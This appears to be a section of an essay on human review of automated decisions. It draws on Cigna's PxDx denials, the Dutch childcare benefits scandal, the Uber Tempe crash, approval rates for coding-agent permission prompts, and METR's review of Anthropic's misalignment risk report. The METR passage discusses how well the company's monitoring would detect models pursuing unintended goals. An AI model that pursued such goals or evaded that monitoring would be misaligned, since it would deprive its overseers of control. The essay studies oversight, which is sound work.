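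Making reviewers liable for outcomes can also discourage them from using the AI at all. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a platform that decides how much liability its doctors bear. Doctors switch from AI-assisted to independent diagnosis when their share passes a threshold, which is lower if errors are more costly and higher if working independently takes more effort. The platform does best by keeping their share below that threshold. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that whoever sets the liability may not want reviewers to work as independently as they could.

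If Tomas instead has to answer for how well he checks, the ombudsman can ask whether he looked at the dates of Ana's late payments. The ombudsman can judge him on that even if nobody ever learns whether she would have repaid, and a careful decision that turns out badly need not count against him. This seems the best fit for most human review, because reviewers control how they check but usually not the result. Checking can become a ritual, though. If the bank records only whether Tomas opened each file, he may open them without reading them. The bank would learn more by asking him about the contents of a few files, or by planting errors to see whether he finds them. Even thorough checking won't help much if he can't tell good recommendations from bad ones.

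A bank can easily end up making reviewers answer only for disagreeing with the machine, by requiring a written reason for every override but none for agreement. This encourages Tomas to agree. Overriding less would make the bank's decisions more accurate if he had his original habits, but less accurate if he overrode only when he had private information.

The bank could still ask for reasons without rewarding agreement if it also made Tomas explain a random sample of the recommendations he accepted.

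## Case records: what reviewers did and who answered for the harm

Inquiry reports, court papers and investigative journalism, unlike most experiments, describe reviewers whose decisions affected real people, and what happened afterwards. Useful questions about each case are what the reviewer could see, how long they had, whether they could refuse, and who faced consequences.

### Cigna's bulk denials

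Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, has used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", for more than a decade. A list pairs certain cheap tests and treatments with the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover them. Software compares each bill with the list, and Cigna's doctors sign the denials when the two don't match.

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum, brought the PxDx process to public attention. Former executives explained that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars because a nurse had to screen the claim and a doctor had to review it, so small bills were cheaper to pay. The cost of review had therefore protected patients from denials of small claims, regardless of how accurate the doctors were. PxDx removed most of that cost while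 keeping the doctor's signature.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one of them said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

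Cigna disputes much of this. Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays most of the claims automatically, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It also said that nobody loses care, because the review follows treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra, because in-network doctors should not bill them for a denied claim. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative. It said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

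The two accounts differ more about how long the doctors took than about what they saw. Even Cigna's description does not mention the patient's medical records, where a reviewer would find most of the private information that could justify an override.

Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although it is hard to document a deficiency without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The software may have applied its list correctly. If so, the error was in the list, and a reviewer who only checked the bill against the same list would not have found it.

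### Whether Cigna's doctors could refuse

Cigna says its doctors could approve a denial if they agreed with it, which implies they could also disagree. ProPublica did not report that anyone had forbidden them to disagree. But Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had handled, and a doctor who opened every file would have fallen far behind.

Better evidence of such pressure comes from another part of Cigna. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the work of Debby Day, who reviewed nurses' recommendations. These came from people, not from PxDx, but her position was otherwise much like that of someone reviewing AI decisions. Cigna's spreadsheet listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Day took longer and found serious mistakes. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a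 patient's neck as unnecessary, when the injury was to the hip and the scan was needed.

In 2020 Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required her to raise her productivity score to at least 70%, and told her she could lose her job if she failed. She said she had repeatedly asked how the company measured the quality of decisions. On a recorded call, her manager said nobody was asking her not to do quality work, but then returned to the subject of speed.

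Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said that it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It also argued that pressure to work fast would not favour denials, since approving everything would be quicker. Day and another former Cigna doctor said denying was quicker, because the nurses had already written the text of the denial. Either way, Cigna measured her speed but apparently not the errors she caught. A reviewer in that position can refuse a bad recommendation, but doing so slows her down, and her employer judges her on speed.

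### Where the Cigna litigation stands

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Most of the case depends on ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which requires health plan administrators to follow the plan's terms. The patients say that their plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and that software decided instead.

Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its doctors made the decisions because they were the ones using PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. It held that if a plan promises a decision by a medical director, the insurer cannot let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". European guidance on the GDPR treats token review similarly, but in this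 case the duty came from the wording of an insurance plan.

This ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors had done, because at that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The judge dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six could not challenge PxDx because Cigna gave evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through it, and they offered no evidence in reply.

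In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary. A rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but it is much simpler than most of what people now call AI, so the case is better evidence about how people review automated decisions in general than about how they review AI.

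By August 2026, more than three years after the first report, no court had decided whether Cigna's review was lawful. Two of the original patients, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, were still pursuing the case. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides said that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone in their position. The trial date was 30 November 2027, and a similar lawsuit was under way in Connecticut.

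Both lawsuits are against Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed the denials. That seems right, because the company made the important decisions when it wrote the list. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. It added the test to the list after an internal presentation estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A forum that questioned only the doctors who later signed those denials would miss the people who decided to add the test.

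### A reversal rate from another lawsuit

Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong, though some accounts give a figure. Tian Pan's *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* describes an insurer whose doctors denied over 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each, and adds that federal administrative law judges reversed about 90% of the denials that reached them. The number of denials and the 1.2 seconds come from the Cigna case, but the 90% appears to come from a lawsuit against a different insurer, UnitedHealth.

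That lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long elderly patients will need care after leaving hospital. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients allege that "over 90 percent" of denials are reversed through the insurer's own appeal process or by administrative law judges. These judges hear appeals under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and the UnitedHealth patients had Medicare plans. The patients in the California case against Cigna had employer plans, so the mention of these judges suggests that the figure does not belong to that case.

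The 90% figure is also only an allegation. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies it and says the figure appears to describe the whole market for private Medicare plans. The patients also allege that UnitedHealth told employees to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the model's prediction and disciplined those who did not. If true, this allegation would settle whether the reviewers could refuse, but UnitedHealth denies it too.

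The reversal rate, even if correct, covers only appealed denials, but the complaint treats it as the error rate for all denials. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal (a figure it takes from a study of a different kind of insurance). If so, 20 of every 10,000 denials lead to an appeal, and 18 of those appeals succeed. These results don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

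The real reversal rate reported for Cigna also concerns other decisions. According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee wrote in May 2023 that patients in Cigna's private Medicare plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. So about 16 of every 100 refusals were overturned, four were upheld, and 80 were never appealed. If the appeals were decided correctly, between about 16% and 96% of the refusals were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal PxDx denials, which would leave an even larger share unreviewed.

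### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, introduced a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, and for many families the trouble started with that check.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the staff who did these checks got no information about why the model had given a family a high score. They could examine the family's paperwork, but they could not judge whether the reason for suspicion was a good one or notice that nationality had counted against someone. It is less clear how long they spent on each file than how long Cigna's reviewers spent.

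A check like this can also make a bad model look good. Suppose one family in ten has a mistake in its paperwork, whatever its nationality. If the model sends mostly foreign families for review, most of the mistakes staff find will be in foreign families' paperwork, and anyone who looks only at the results may conclude that the model was right to flag them.

The reviewers also had little room for leniency. For years the tax authority demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small error or a missing payment, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until 2019. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Even a reviewer who knew exactly how the score worked would still have applied the repayment rule. Much of the harm also came from investigations of whole childcare agencies, which did not depend on the score.

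In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo advising that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. She had the information and courage a reviewer needs, but no power to change the decisions.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros over its use of nationality data, and the state began paying each affected parent at least 30,000 euros in compensation. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation.

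Institutions answered for the harm more fully in this case than in the others. It does not fit the moral crumple zone pattern, because the staff who checked the files did not take most of the blame. But it took journalists, members of parliament and the parents themselves to bring about that accountability, years after many of the families had lost their money. Nobody with power had acted on any warning from the manual review.

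### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the driver had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up only about a second before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

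The report also describes how little the car would have helped her. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay its response by one second so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden braking. The warning sounded with about 0.2 seconds left, which gave the driver almost no time to react if she was relying on it, whereas she had more than five seconds if she was watching the road. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

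The Uber driver was free to take over at any moment, which makes this case different from Cigna and the Dutch tax office, but she had no help in staying alert. Uber had put two people in each test car until late 2017, then cut this to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. People watch automated systems less closely when those systems seldom fail, and the NTSB criticised Uber for having no adequate way to deal with this. The agency named Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing causes.

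The legal consequences were much more uneven than the NTSB's findings. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The next year the driver was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's relatives.

Madeleine Elish's idea fits the criminal outcome well, but the driver was not powerless. She had looked away from the road, and most people would think she deserved some of the blame. But criminal law dealt only with her conduct, even though the NTSB found that the company's choices had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. The NTSB could say so because its task was to explain the crash and recommend changes, not to prove anyone guilty. After the crash, Uber went back to using two people per car, which probably improved safety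 more than the conviction did.

### People supervising coding agents

An AI coding agent can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and it often asks for permission first. In theory, these are good conditions for review. The programmer can usually see the command, take as long as they like and refuse it. If the agent deletes something important, the programmer or their employer will generally suffer the loss.

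Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while long-time users did so in more than 40%. But long-time users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

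The 93% approval rate doesn't show how good the review is, even if it sounds like rubber-stamping, and the same is true of any count of overrides. If an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are harmful, and the user refuses 70, those refusals could include all of the harmful requests or none of them.

| | Harmful requests refused (of 20) | Good requests refused (of 980) | Correction rate | Harmful override rate |
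|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible user | 20 | 50 | 100% | 5.1% |
| User who refuses at random | 1.4 | 68.6 | 7% | 7% |
| Worst possible user | 0 | 70 | 0% | 7.1% |

Refusing a harmful request counts here as correcting it. All three users approve 93% of the 1,000 requests and refuse the other 70. We can draw conclusions from the approval rate only if we know how many requests were harmful. If 100 had been, each user would have approved at least 30 of them.

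Interruptions are just as hard to interpret. A programmer may stop the agent because it is about to make a mistake, because they have changed their mind, or because they are in a hurry. Anthropic's data don't show whether users made the right choice. Dissanayake and colleagues had to plant defects in the code to measure how often people missed them.

High approval rates are a reason to ask for permission less often. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining the agent to certain files and network connections had cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. These limits reduce the damage a bad command can do, whether or not anyone reads it. It would be worth testing whether people review the remaining requests more carefully.

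### Outsiders who review a developer

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its own models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that the models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but its published review called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The public would have learned none of this if METR had only been able to approve or reject the report. METR's reasons matter more than its verdict, because a conclusion that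 depends on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model.

Access also changed METR's view. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR and the Cigna reviewers both agreed with most of what they were given, but only METR had looked at the underlying evidence and told other people what was wrong with it.

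METR could not override a decision by Anthropic to release a model, and it does not have an ombudsman's power to order a remedy. It can question the company, judge its answers and damage its reputation, but it is a forum in Bovens's sense only if public criticism counts as a consequence.

The right to publish has limits too. In the same month, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. When METR published an assessment in November of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers had to take METR's word for part of the argument.

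### Why failures give no rates

A single well-documented case can refute the claim that a human reviewer guarantees safety or accountability. The Tempe crash shows that a person with full power to intervene can fail to do so, and the Dutch scandal shows that officials can check files for years without learning why they are checking them. Cases can also reveal causes that experiments usually leave out, such as the threat of dismissal tied to Day's productivity score.

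Case records can't show how often review fails. Suppose 1,000 organisations have reviewers and ten of them have a disaster. If journalists investigate only those ten, review will have failed in every case they report, even though it led to disaster in only 1% of organisations. Counting disasters wouldn't show what share of errors reviewers correct either, because the other 990 organisations may have missed many smaller errors that nobody noticed, and there is no inquiry when a loan officer overturns a bad refusal.

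These records probably make accountability look more common than it is, because cases in which nobody answered for the harm are the least likely to leave a public record. Court papers are also biased, because each side is trying to win. Much of what we know about PxDx comes from leaked documents, former employees and lawyers, and the trial may change it.

To estimate how often reviewers catch errors, an organisation would have to draw a random sample of ordinary decisions, including those nobody complained about, and have someone with the full file decide them again. Cigna could do this by opening the files for a random sample of its PxDx denials and deciding those claims again.
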